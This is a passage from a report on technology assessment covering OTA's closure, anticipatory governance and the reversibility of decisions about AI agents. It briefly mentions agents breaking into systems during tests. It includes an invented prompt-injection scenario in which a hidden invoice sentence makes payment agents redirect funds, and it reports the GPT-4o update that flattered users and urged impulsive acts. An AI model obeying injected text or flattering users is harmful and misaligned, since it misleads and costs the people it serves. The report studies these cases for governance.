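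The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. Its full studies typically took 18 to 24 months, and a Congress lasts two years. If a committee requested an 18-month study more than six months into a Congress, the report would not be ready before that Congress ended. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that reports had often come out after members had made their decisions.

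OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted that its reports sometimes came too late. But he told Leary (1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*) that his researchers gave committees interim reports and testimony while a study was still under way. Former staff added that most of OTA's subjects were long-term problems that Congress kept revisiting, so a report that missed one bill could still be in time for the next. Slowness is also an odd reason to prefer the National Academies, one of the replacements that Packard and Mack suggested, because their studies regularly took longer than OTA's.

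Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially after its pessimistic reports on missile defence, but that does not seem to have been enough to close the office. OTA published its first paper on missile defence in April 1984, when Republicans held the White House and the Senate. Congress raised the limit on OTA's staff from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began that October, and the office's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992. Even the Heritage Foundation, which attacked the missile paper, called for a thorough review of OTA rather than its abolition.

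Resentment may still have mattered in 1995, once the critics had the votes. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans considered OTA too liberal but rarely said so in public, so Packard's speeches cannot show how much resentment counted. Individual members' behaviour is some evidence against a purely partisan explanation. In the late 1970s Hatch clashed so badly with OTA's director over a planned study of population growth that the director resigned, yet in 1995 Hatch co-sponsored the amendment to save the office.

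### Who would miss it?

Because OTA took its requests from committee leaders and its governing board, most members of Congress did not deal with it directly. The elections of 1992 and 1994 brought in many new members, and according to The New Atlantis, the newest were practically unaware that OTA existed. In March 1995, FYI quoted a *Congressional Quarterly* article that called OTA "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it.

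The other agencies that served Congress faced the same majority in the same year. The Congressional Research Service, which took questions from every member, kept its funding level. A decade later it was answering about half a million questions a year, or more than 900 for each of the 535 members. GAO, which was far larger than OTA, survived but had to plan for a 25% cut over two years.

The Congressional Budget Office gained $1.1 million and 13 posts. Earlier in 1995 Congress had passed a law against imposing costs on states and cities without paying for them, and it needed the office to estimate those costs. The new majority was therefore willing to spend more on expert staff when its own programme depended on them, but nothing it planned to do in 1995 depended on OTA.

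The wish to cut Congress's own budget before other spending explains the timing of OTA's closure better than any complaint about its work. Packard calculated that if the whole federal budget shrank in proportion to his bill, the deficit would fall by $133 billion in a year. His bill also abolished free copies of the *Congressional Record* for constituents and ended the subsidy for flags flown over the Capitol. OTA accounted for only about 1% of Congress's budget, but closing it provided about a tenth of the final bill's $205.7 million in savings and let the majority say that it had abolished an entire agency.

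The leadership's refusal of Houghton's compromise suggests that abolishing OTA mattered more to it than the money still in dispute. His plan would have cut OTA's budget by about a third and its staff by 50 of 190. The remaining dispute was over $15 million, or 0.7% of a $2.18 billion bill. Some members had another reason to vote against the plan, because Packard warned that it would force the Library of Congress to leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. Fazio answered that the House version was already $26 million below its spending limit, and that this unspent money could cover the cost instead.

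For most of its life, OTA was slow and critics called it redundant and biased, so those complaints alone cannot explain why it closed in 1995 and not in 1985. The new majority explains the date, and the lack of members who depended on OTA helps explain why the majority chose that agency to close. Chance probably played a part too. If five senators had switched sides on 20 July, Mack's motion would have failed, and the negotiators would have faced two chambers that wanted to keep OTA in some form.

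### Did serving both parties keep OTA alive?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered the best-known scholarly explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argued that OTA was neutral because neutrality helped it survive. A president's adviser works for one person and gains by being loyal, but OTA worked for many committees in two chambers, and its budget depended on members of both parties. Taking one chairman's side would have made enemies of others who could cut its funding, so setting out options without choosing between them was a sensible strategy as well as a principle. In Bimber's view, OTA lasted as long as it did because it served both parties.

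OTA's early history supports him. In its first years, members of the governing board placed their own aides on OTA's staff. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, became the board's chairman for a second time in 1977. Within months, OTA's first director resigned and a Republican left the board, calling it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over the office. The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the practice of appointing members' aides, even though a senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget if he did. OTA's reputation and work improved after that.

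A simpler possible explanation is that OTA survived because the Democrats protected it. They controlled the House from OTA's creation until January 1995, and the first Republican House in 40 years closed OTA within nine months. The years from 1981 to 1987, when Republicans controlled the Senate, are a partial test. The Senate kept funding OTA, as Bimber's theory predicts, but the Democratic House could have blocked an attempt to abolish it. The 1995 votes are just as hard to interpret. Most Republicans opposed OTA, as the simpler explanation predicts, but OTA would have lost in the House without the 30 or so who supported it.

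Bimber's argument also explains OTA's long survival better than its end. Neutrality gave members fewer reasons to attack OTA, but it gave none of them a strong reason to defend it. John Gibbons, who ran the office for 14 years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one". A body that favoured one side would have had more committed supporters but would have been in danger every time power changed hands. OTA might have done better to stay neutral and let ordinary members request short studies, so that more of them had a reason to keep it.

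### What happened in Denmark and Flanders?

The Danish Board of Technology, which had developed the consensus conference, lost its state funding when a new government drew up its budget in late 2011. It became an independent foundation in 2012, so some accounts date its closure to 2011 and others to 2012. The foundation still runs public consultations and technology assessments, but it has to find clients and research grants to pay for them. This makes it harder to fund projects that nobody wants to commission, such as an early look at an obscure technology.

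The Flemish Parliament created its own institute in 2000 and later renamed it the Institute Society and Technology. Members of parliament held half the seats on its board, and outside experts held the rest. The parliament closed it in 2012.

Accounts of the Danish and Flemish closures attribute them mainly to the need to save money in the lean years after the financial crisis. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the governments chose to cut these bodies in particular. As with OTA, closing them saved little money, and few people's work would stop without them. There is also much less published evidence about these decisions than about OTA's closure, so it is harder to tell whether complaints about the institutes' work played a part.

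The Danish case shows that a good reputation does little to protect an assessment body from closure. Researchers and governments in many countries had copied the board's methods, but they had no say in the Danish budget.

### What protects the survivors?

A 1983 law created France's OPECST. The 18 deputies and 18 senators who sit on it would lose their positions, and a way to become known for expertise on a subject, if they voted to close it. OTA had hardly any defenders with a similar personal stake outside its governing board.

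The British office, POST, started in 1989 with money from outside donors. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, so members had seen what it could do before they committed to it. POST can also produce many of its four-page briefings for the price of one large study.

TAB, the German office, gets a different kind of protection from its contract. The institute in Karlsruhe has held the contract since 1990, usually for five years at a time, and members who are unhappy with the work can hire another institute without abolishing the office. The staff also belong to a large research organisation that doesn't depend on the Bundestag for most of its money. But each renewal gives members an occasion to ask whether they need the office at all. Choosing subjects by consensus may help here, because it gives every party a stake in the results.

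The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is the closest comparison to the Danish board. Both began in 1986, relied on government money and worked for the public as well as for parliament. However, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences hosts the Dutch institute. In 2004 the institute took on a second task, studying how the country's research system works, so the ministry that funds it had a use for it even when parliament was not paying attention.

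| Body | Founded | Who chooses or approves its subjects | Possible protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 | Committees and an evenly split governing board | Neutrality between the parties | Congress ended its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | 1986 | Its own board | Parliament and the public as clients | Lost its state funding; a foundation since 2012 |
| Flemish institute | 2000 | A board of members of parliament and outside experts | Cross-party control | The Flemish Parliament closed it in 2012 |
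| OPECST | 1983 | Committees and groups in parliament | Members carry out the studies | Still open |
| Rathenau Instituut | 1986 | Its own board | Outside host and several clients | Still open |
| POST | 1989 | A board of members of both houses and outside experts | Short, cheap briefings | Still open |
| TAB | 1990 | All parties, by consensus | Outside host and a renewable contract | Still open |

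Several of these protections look weaker because bodies that closed had them too. Cross-party control is common among the survivors, but OTA had an evenly split board and the Flemish institute had members of parliament on its board. Such control may help a body avoid accusations of bias, but it did not keep either of these open. The Danish board closed despite having several clients. Short briefings have probably helped POST, but OTA also produced summaries, including one-page versions for members of Congress.

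An outside host looks more promising, because two of the four survivors have one and none of the three closed bodies did. But that pattern could easily arise by chance. If hosts made no difference, the probability that both hosted bodies would be among the four survivors is

(4/7) × (3/6) = 2/7

or about 29%. Even a feature that all four survivors had and all three closed bodies lacked would be only moderately strong evidence. A match that good would occur by chance once in 35 times, and anyone who looked at enough features would sooner or later find one.

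The seven bodies are not a random sample either. They are among the best known, and they work in political systems that differ in many ways at once. Congress writes its own budget and can abolish an agency against the president's wishes, while European governments usually control a majority in parliament. The bodies that have lasted could also still be closed, since the Danish board would certainly have been counted among the secure and admired ones in 2010.

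The 1995 decision is more informative than a comparison of totals because it shows what happened to four agencies under the same majority. The agency that closed was the one whose work the fewest members used. This offers some support for designing an assessment body so that many members have a practical reason to want it, but it does not show that any particular arrangement will keep a body open when a new government is looking for savings.

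### Where did OTA's work go?

OTA's staff hurried to finish what they could. Herdman expected to publish 60 to 65 reports in the final year, compared with about 50 in a normal year. Some larger studies were too far from completion to finish, including one on weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small states. A former OTA employee told The New Atlantis that after the 2001 anthrax attacks on Congress, members searched out the office's old reports on such weapons.

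The replacements OTA's opponents had named took over only part of its work. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Academies hired about 50 former OTA employees, so some of the expertise survived outside Congress.

GAO came closest to filling the gap. It set up a small centre for technology and engineering in 2000. The next year Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment and to report by June 2002. Three senators asked it to examine technologies for border control, and GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. The National Academies helped it arrange two meetings, where 35 outside experts advised it on the technology and its consequences for privacy. GAO published the report in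 November 2002, five months after the deadline.

GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than OTA published in a typical year once it was established. This is further evidence against the claim that OTA had duplicated existing work. If GAO had already been doing OTA's work in 1995, it would not have needed a trial six years later, and it would probably have published more than about one assessment a year. However, the count ignores differences in length and quality, and it omits science and technology work that GAO did not label as technology assessment.

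In 2019, at the direction of Congress, GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO planned to expand it from 49 to 140 analysts, close to the 143 employees that Congress had allowed OTA. By then GAO's efforts were also affecting the debate over whether to revive OTA. Congress had commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, to study Congress's need for scientific advice. The study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating an office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's ability to do such work since 2002.

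As of 2020, GAO's technology assessments still had no statute of their own. Congress had asked for them in the reports that accompany its yearly budget bills, and a later committee could withdraw that support by leaving the request out. OTA, by contrast, still had a founding law in force but no money or staff.

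## What does anticipatory governance add, and does it work?

In anticipatory governance, the people developing a technology consider its effects while they can still change the design. Social researchers who have tried this approach say that some scientists and engineers changed how they worked. There is much less evidence that it has changed what governments or companies decide, partly because many exercises end without committing anyone to act on the results.

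### Where did the idea come from?

The idea grew partly out of frustration with bodies like OTA. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) complained that such offices depended on political requests and had little contact with laboratories. The offices advised legislators on how to adapt to a technology after scientists had developed it. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work alongside scientists and engineers from the start, as a US government report had proposed in 1947.

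Dutch researchers had partly done this in the 1980s and 1990s with constructive technology assessment, largely under the office that became the Rathenau Instituut. They identified who had a stake in a technology, tested it early under controlled conditions to find unexpected effects, and arranged discussions between designers and the public. They wanted designers to treat social effects as a design criterion, like weight or cost, before the technology became entrenched.

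Guston and Sarewitz's version, real-time technology assessment, leaves out the controlled trials and adds historical comparisons and regular surveys. They illustrated it with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. One idea at the time was to release tiny crystals into polluted air, with pores shaped to capture particular pollutants. For these crystals, the four activities they proposed would run roughly as follows:

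1. Social researchers study how people reacted to earlier technologies, such as genetically modified crops.
2. They use publications and interviews to map which laboratories are developing the crystals and where the work is heading.
3. They use surveys and media coverage to follow public hopes and fears, such as a worry about breathing in the crystals.
4. They write a scenario, ask engineers and members of the public to revise it together, and record whether the engineers then change their plans.

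The last step makes the approach testable. If the engineers' later choices fit the revised scenario better than the original one, the discussion may have influenced them. But the engineers might have made those choices anyway, and nobody can tell without similar laboratories for comparison.

*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) developed these ideas into anticipatory governance, which combines foresight, public engagement, and bringing social questions into laboratory work. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* adds that this capacity should be spread throughout society. Guston and Sarewitz had used hurricanes to show how people can prepare without a forecast. Nobody can predict a particular storm far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans reduce the damage from whichever storm arrives.

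A broader approach called responsible innovation followed. Stilgoe and Guston explain in *Responsible research and innovation* that anticipatory governance had often relied on a narrow group of volunteers, such as academic scientists. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten therefore proposed four habits for the whole research system: anticipating effects, including more people, examining one's own assumptions, and responding to what one learns. Britain's main funder of engineering research adopted a version of this. European policymakers also had a practical motive, because the public's rejection of genetically modified crops had surprised them. In the Netherlands, the rollout of smart energy meters had failed after officials recognised privacy concerns too late.

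### What happened in the nanotechnology programme?

The main trial of anticipatory governance took place in the United States. According to Bosso (2016), the hope was to deal with possibly irreversible harms much earlier than with previous technologies. A 2003 law on nanotechnology required research on the technology's social effects, the integration of social concerns into laboratory work, and regular public input.

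*The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) gives an insider's account of what followed, as Guston worked at Arizona State University, one of the two universities funded. The National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, had planned to spend about $13 million on one centre for nanotechnology in society. Instead it gave $6.2 million to Arizona State and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. Together the centres received about $2.2 million a year, less than 0.6% of the more than $400 million that the federal nanotechnology initiative cost in 2001. With less money than it had asked for, the Arizona centre dropped two of its four planned themes, including the one on environment, health and safety.

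For foresight, the centre's staff wrote short scenes about possible future products, based on the scientific literature. Nanotechnology researchers checked the scenes for technical mistakes before students and other groups discussed them. The centre also held scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was developing a table-top device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before a patient had symptoms. Guston reports that the workshop led the laboratory's researchers to change the focus of some of their work.

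The largest public engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum in the spring of 2008. It adapted the Danish consensus conference to six places across the United States, held some of the discussion online, and dealt with the use of nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston concluded that ordinary people can reach discerning judgements about a technology still being developed. Other researchers raised concerns about the quality of the online discussion and about how much the process demanded of participants.

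For integration, social researchers worked inside laboratories. Erik Fisher, one of Guston's co-authors, developed the method as a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. *Ethnographic invention* (2007) explains that he wanted to test it because ethics programmes assumed that more reflective scientists would work differently, but few studies had shown this. Fisher used a simple model of a decision to structure his conversations with engineers during their normal work. The model covers the choice someone faces, what they are considering, what else they could do, and what might follow. Suppose a student is choosing a solvent and mentions only price and purity. A question about alternatives might lead the student to notice that a less toxic solvent would work just as well.

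Ten doctoral students later used the method in 20 laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, each lasting about 12 weeks. According to Guston, the studies typically led to greater awareness, changes in laboratory practice, and contact that continued afterwards. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, which describes a more recent use of the method, divides the process into three stages: assumptions about society influence the research without anyone noticing, the researcher becomes aware of them, and the researcher may then deliberately change something.

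These results are encouraging, but they come from people who designed or promoted the approach. Laboratories that agree to host a social researcher are also probably more open to change than most. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* points out that the method does not explicitly aim to steer research towards a particular outcome. An engineer can therefore think carefully about the social effects of a project without changing it.

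Such conversations may also stay close to what researchers already worry about. In a related teaching project at Arizona State, a team joined five meetings of a research group that experimented mostly on primates. The group talked mainly about the ethical treatment of its animals, which is a separate question from how the research might eventually affect society.

In a stronger test, social researchers would go first to a randomly chosen half of the willing laboratories, and outsiders who did not know which half would compare the decisions recorded in the two groups. Even a clear difference would be only weak evidence of an effect on which research governments fund or which products companies sell.

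Nanotechnology was also a weak test of whether anticipation prevents harm, because when a feared disaster does not happen, it is hard to tell whether preparation prevented it or there was never much to prevent. In 2000 the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disastrous self-replicating machines, while the US government promised sweeping benefits. Ten years later, Guston wrote that most nanotechnology products on sale showed little sign of revolutionary potential.

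### Does imagining the future distract people from the present?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 that speculation about new technologies tends to slide from "if" to "then". Someone might ask what would follow if brain scanners could read thoughts, and a few sentences later discuss how to regulate mind-reading as though it were coming. People have limited attention for ethical problems, so time spent on unlikely futures leaves less for problems that already exist.

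Nordmann writes in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that fracking for oil and gas took policymakers and technology assessors by surprise because they expected the latest science, not an old technique, to determine where energy would come from. He also doubts that people today can fairly judge a very different future, because a new technology changes the values of those who grow up with it. He prefers to prepare for surprises in the world as it is, as firefighters do when they rehearse for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station. They can rehearse this because aeroplane crashes and nuclear power stations are both familiar.

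The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that thought experiments are a kind of speculation too, and that ethics relies on them. Nordmann answered that thought experiments are not meant to describe what is coming. Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices.

Nordmann and Guston agree more than this exchange suggests. Nordmann has no objection to people imagining other worlds and asking whether they would want to live in them, and Guston does not treat scenarios as predictions. They disagree about whether imagining possible futures makes people better prepared. For AI agents, whether it does depends on the scenario. Agents have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so preparing for another break-in takes little speculation. A plan for a society in which agents run most companies is much more open to Nordmann's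 objection.

### What if nobody acts on the results?

People can take part in an exercise without gaining any influence over the technology. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* describes an event at the European Parliament where campaign groups and trade unions presented their positions on nanotechnology. The organisers wanted them to discuss workplace safety and precaution with scientists and companies. Representatives of both attended and shared these concerns, but they responded little to what the groups said. Participants generally treated a point as a common concern only after a moderator had identified it as one.

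French public debates on nanotechnology had a similar result, according to the philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent's account, as summarised in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*. The debates began in 2005 amid fierce controversy. By the 2010s, the hope that scientists and the public would shape the technology together had given way to the more modest aim of learning from each other.

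Defenders can fairly say that learning has some value. Sclove notes in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Issues in Science and Technology) that OTA never developed a way to gather the informed views of ordinary people, and the 2008 forum showed one way to do it. But Guston himself asked who would run such a forum with the goal of directly influencing policy. An agency could partly do this by promising in advance to answer every recommendation publicly and explain each refusal. It would keep the final decision but would find it more awkward to ignore the participants.

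Officials can ignore experts' foresight too, which Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, calls a waste of resources. Ahern also argues that foresight need not lead directly to a new rule, because it can help a government decide where to send money and staff. That is reasonable, but officials could then call almost any exercise a success unless they say beforehand what they expect it to change, as TAMI's members proposed for assessment bodies.

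### What have governments and experts done about AI?

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has turned the approach into advice for governments. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: building values into innovation, foresight and technology assessment, public engagement, adaptable regulation, and international cooperation. Ministers welcomed it at a meeting in Paris in April 2024 (OECD, 2024). The OECD expects governments to apply these elements differently as a technology develops. Quantum computing's risks are still speculative, whereas AI already has principles and some regulation, so governing AI may be more about filling gaps and coordinating. For agents, governments still have to work out who will look for the gaps and what to do when they find one.

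In the same spring, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to ask experts about the future of AI governance in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and after each round they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Organisers usually hope the answers will converge, but in a Policy Delphi they want to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them.

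Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, and 29 answered at least one round. Ten worked for think tanks or campaign groups, nine were academics, seven were EU policymakers and three came from industry. In the first round, 22 people answered 18 questions, many of them about how likely and how desirable various developments were. In the second, 19 people answered 12 questions about policy options. Only 12 took part in both, because the researchers admitted new experts to widen the range of views. The second group received only general findings from the first round. The experts could not compare their answers with the group's and revise them, so the study resembled two linked surveys more than a typical Delphi study.

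The table gives average answers from the first round, from 1 (very unlikely or undesirable) to 5 (very likely or desirable).

| Development | How likely | How desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Strong global institutions or treaties on AI exist by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar ways to take part in AI governance | 2.82 | 4.14 |
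| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the columns a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts thought the most desirable policies were the least probable. This conclusion is slightly overstated, because the averages for global institutions and citizen panels are just below 3, the neutral answer. As a group, the experts were closer to unsure than to pessimistic.

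The experts agreed most clearly about enforcement. 84% said that giving regulators enough resources was important for keeping EU rules on AI useful as the technology changes. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, and which ranked last of six options. About 80% opposed continued reliance on industry to regulate itself. The experts disagreed about EU regulation of the chips and computing power behind AI, which 58% supported, and about whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced models. Some were most concerned about harms to society in the next few years, others about threats to human survival.

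Each question received about 20 answers, so one person changing their mind moves a result by about 5 percentage points. The study also combines neighbouring answers when measuring consensus. It reports "high" consensus that severe restrictions on large models were "neutral to unlikely", but half of the people counted in that consensus had chosen neutral. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that having so few people from industry may have increased support for formal regulation.

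The experts answered questions about AI in general in mid-2024, so we can learn little about agents in particular from the results. The advice on enforcement still applies, because a rule about agents is little use if no one can check whether companies follow it. One academic made a similar point about citizen participation, saying it was even more important to define how people's views would influence decisions.

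### How could an exercise about agents end in a decision?

*Foresight study on the governance of new technologies* describes how researchers used four scenarios to test ways of governing nanotechnology. A public body could do the same for AI agents, and also agree in advance what it will do if part of a scenario starts to come true.

Suppose 300 local councils let AI agents pay their suppliers. (This example is invented.) The councils' shared fraud office holds a workshop with finance staff, banks, agent developers and small suppliers. In one scenario, criminals hide a sentence in an invoice that makes a popular agent replace the supplier's bank details with the criminals' own. The trick works on every council that uses the agent, so many councils could lose money in the same week.

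The group needs a warning sign that would appear in time. A finance officer suggests counting missing payments, but a supplier points out that councils have 30 days to pay, so nobody would complain for weeks. The group decides that suppliers should get a text message whenever an agent changes their bank details, and be able to dispute the change the same day. The developers agree to record these changes in a common format so that the fraud office can count the disputes.

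The office then has to decide how many disputes should trigger a response. Mistakes and ordinary fraud cause an average of one disputed change a week across all the councils. The office estimates that an attack of this kind would raise the average to eight. If disputes occur independently at an average rate of λ a week, the probability of at least *k* in one week is

1 − Σ λʲ*e*^(−λ)/*j*!, summed over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1

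| Disputes needed to trigger the response | False alarms | Chance of catching the attack in its first full week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About four a year | 99% |
| 4 | About one a year | 96% |
| 5 | About one every five years | 90% |
| 6 | About one every 30 years | 81% |

The planned response is to stop every council's agent from changing bank details for a week, while staff phone suppliers to confirm each change. This is a nuisance but not very expensive, so the office accepts one false alarm a year and sets the threshold at four disputes. If the response were to stop all payments, a threshold of five or six might be more sensible. The councils sign an agreement on which official gives the order, who stands in when that person is away, and what has to happen before the agents get the permission back.

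This plan largely avoids Nordmann's objection because the councils restrict their agents only after the warning sign appears. They do not need to know how likely the attack is, but they do need a rough idea of what it would look like. A different attack, such as one that uses convincing invoices from invented suppliers, might not produce any disputed changes. A patient criminal could also spread out the original attack so that it added only one disputed change a week. The weekly total would then reach four in about one week in seven, so the office would take about seven weeks on average to respond. The office could shorten that delay by also counting disputes over a whole month.

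## Which decisions about AI agents can be undone?

If a council wrongly stops its AI agent from changing suppliers' bank details, it can restore the permission a week later. If it leaves the permission in place and the agent pays a criminal, the council may never get the money back. David Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, because they would often be wrong about a new technology. Companies and governments have already reversed several decisions about AI models, in one case within about four days. Other decisions, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy, are practically permanent.

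### What makes a decision correctable?

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that people learn by finding their own mistakes. Collingridge rejected the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it beforehand. His criteria therefore concern features that people can observe when they decide, such as how long something takes to build.

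He wanted people to keep several options available so that they never depended on one technology. A firm that can move its work between two developers' agents, or back to its own staff, can stop using either developer's agents and still get its work done.

Collingridge also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error. This means that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and that the mistake leaves them little worse off than the right choice would have. A simple sum shows what this involves:

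cost of a mistake = *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *C* + *R*

Here *h* is the damage from each day the mistake continues. People need *t*₁ days to notice it, *t*₂ to decide what to do and *t*₃ to do it, and an off switch shortens only *t*₃. *C* is the control cost, the expense of the remedy itself, and *R* is the damage that no remedy can repair.

Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown in advance, because abandoning them wastes less money. By this standard, a monthly subscription to an agent is safer than a ten-year contract. He also distrusted large units with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations, big irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. These may bring economies of scale once running, but their control cost is high.

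Large projects can also appear to confirm the forecasts behind them, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the planners' forecast seems correct. Because the planners worry mainly about shortages, they overestimate the risks of smaller local generators and energy efficiency.

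Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect these remedies. They also find gaps in the remedies. Collingridge wanted societies to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps, but a problem such as climate change may need large changes soon. Small steps can add up to a transformation, though Genus and Stirling accept that this only partly removes the tension. Collingridge also never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those with little power could influence decisions about it. This matters here because some people may be unable to reverse a decision that others can reverse easily.

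### Five levels of reversibility

Collingridge distinguished between correcting particular errors and controlling a technology's direction. A firm might recover every wrong payment its agent makes and still be unable to stop using agents. The table therefore separates five levels, with rough estimates of how quickly decisions at each level can be undone.

| Decision | Who can reverse it | How fast | Main cost of reversal | What remains |
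|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | The user, often with help from others | Seconds for a draft; days or never for a payment | Staff time | Messages people have read, data with no backup |
| A new model version | The developer | Hours or days, if it kept the old version | Disruption for users | Whatever people did because of the model |
| An organisation's reliance on agents | The organisation | Months or years | Hiring and training | Lost experience |
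| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody | Never | No full remedy exists | Every copy |
| Building data centres and power supplies | Owners and governments | Years | Money already spent | Buildings and long contracts |

Whether someone can undo an action often depends on other people. A user can delete an unwanted draft alone, but needs help from a bank or the recipient to recover a payment. It also depends on preparation. If an agent deletes a shop's order database at 4 p.m. and the last backup dates from midnight, the shop can restore the database in an hour but will lose 16 hours of orders. It could have limited the loss by backing up every hour, or by making deletions take effect only after a week. When speed matters little, a delay like that makes an action reversible with little inconvenience.

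A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace the model for every customer at once. An organisation's reliance on agents is much harder to reverse, because no single person can restore lost skills by giving an order. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a technology as infrastructure once others organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. By that description, an agent can become infrastructure for an accounts office without anyone deciding that it should.

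An office can pay to keep its staff in practice at work it has given to an AI agent. Suppose it spends $30,000 a year to have staff process some invoices by hand. If the agent suddenly became unavailable, staff who had kept in practice would reduce the resulting loss from $400,000 to $100,000, saving $300,000. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of such an interruption is above 10% a year ($30,000 divided by $300,000). Nobody can measure that probability well, but the office can at least calculate how high it would have to be to justify the spending.

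A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For example, a government might restrict the powerful chips that large models need, but this would not retrieve copies already published. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, so the extra value of keeping a choice open is especially large here. Publication does protect users in one way, because nobody can take away a model they run themselves.

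Data centres have most of the features Collingridge warned about, including heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised power supplies. But their owners can use them for other computing, so a mistaken investment in agents need not be a total loss. The hedging circle could still operate, because companies that build for an expected increase in the use of agents will have a strong reason to promote them, if only to fill the capacity.

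### Two reversals of GPT-4o

The best-documented reversals concern chatbots, but developers can replace the model behind an agent in the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and later rolled the update back. The update had made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

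OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had it back and that paying users would get it later that day. The episode lasted about four days, and the remedy was simple because OpenAI still had the earlier version.

Even so, a short mistake can do a lot of damage at ChatGPT's scale. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led one in a million of them (an invented rate) to make a seriously harmful decision, 500 people would have suffered for it, and restoring the old model would not have helped them.

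In August OpenAI made a seemingly similar change when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it restored the old model after users objected (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that some users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning over losing something "like a friend of my heart". Another user found that the new model reasoned less well.

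The two changes had very different effects because people had used the April update for only a few days but GPT-4o for nearly 15 months. The quoted comments are a selection, so we can't tell from them how many people were distressed. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users also needed more time to move their existing work to another model. A firm whose staff have spent a year learning how an agent behaves and writing instructions for it would have the same problem.

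OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Notice makes withdrawing a model less disruptive, but a developer that has just discovered a model is dangerous cannot give two weeks' notice. Customers who might need to stop using an agent immediately therefore have to prepare before there is any sign of trouble.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

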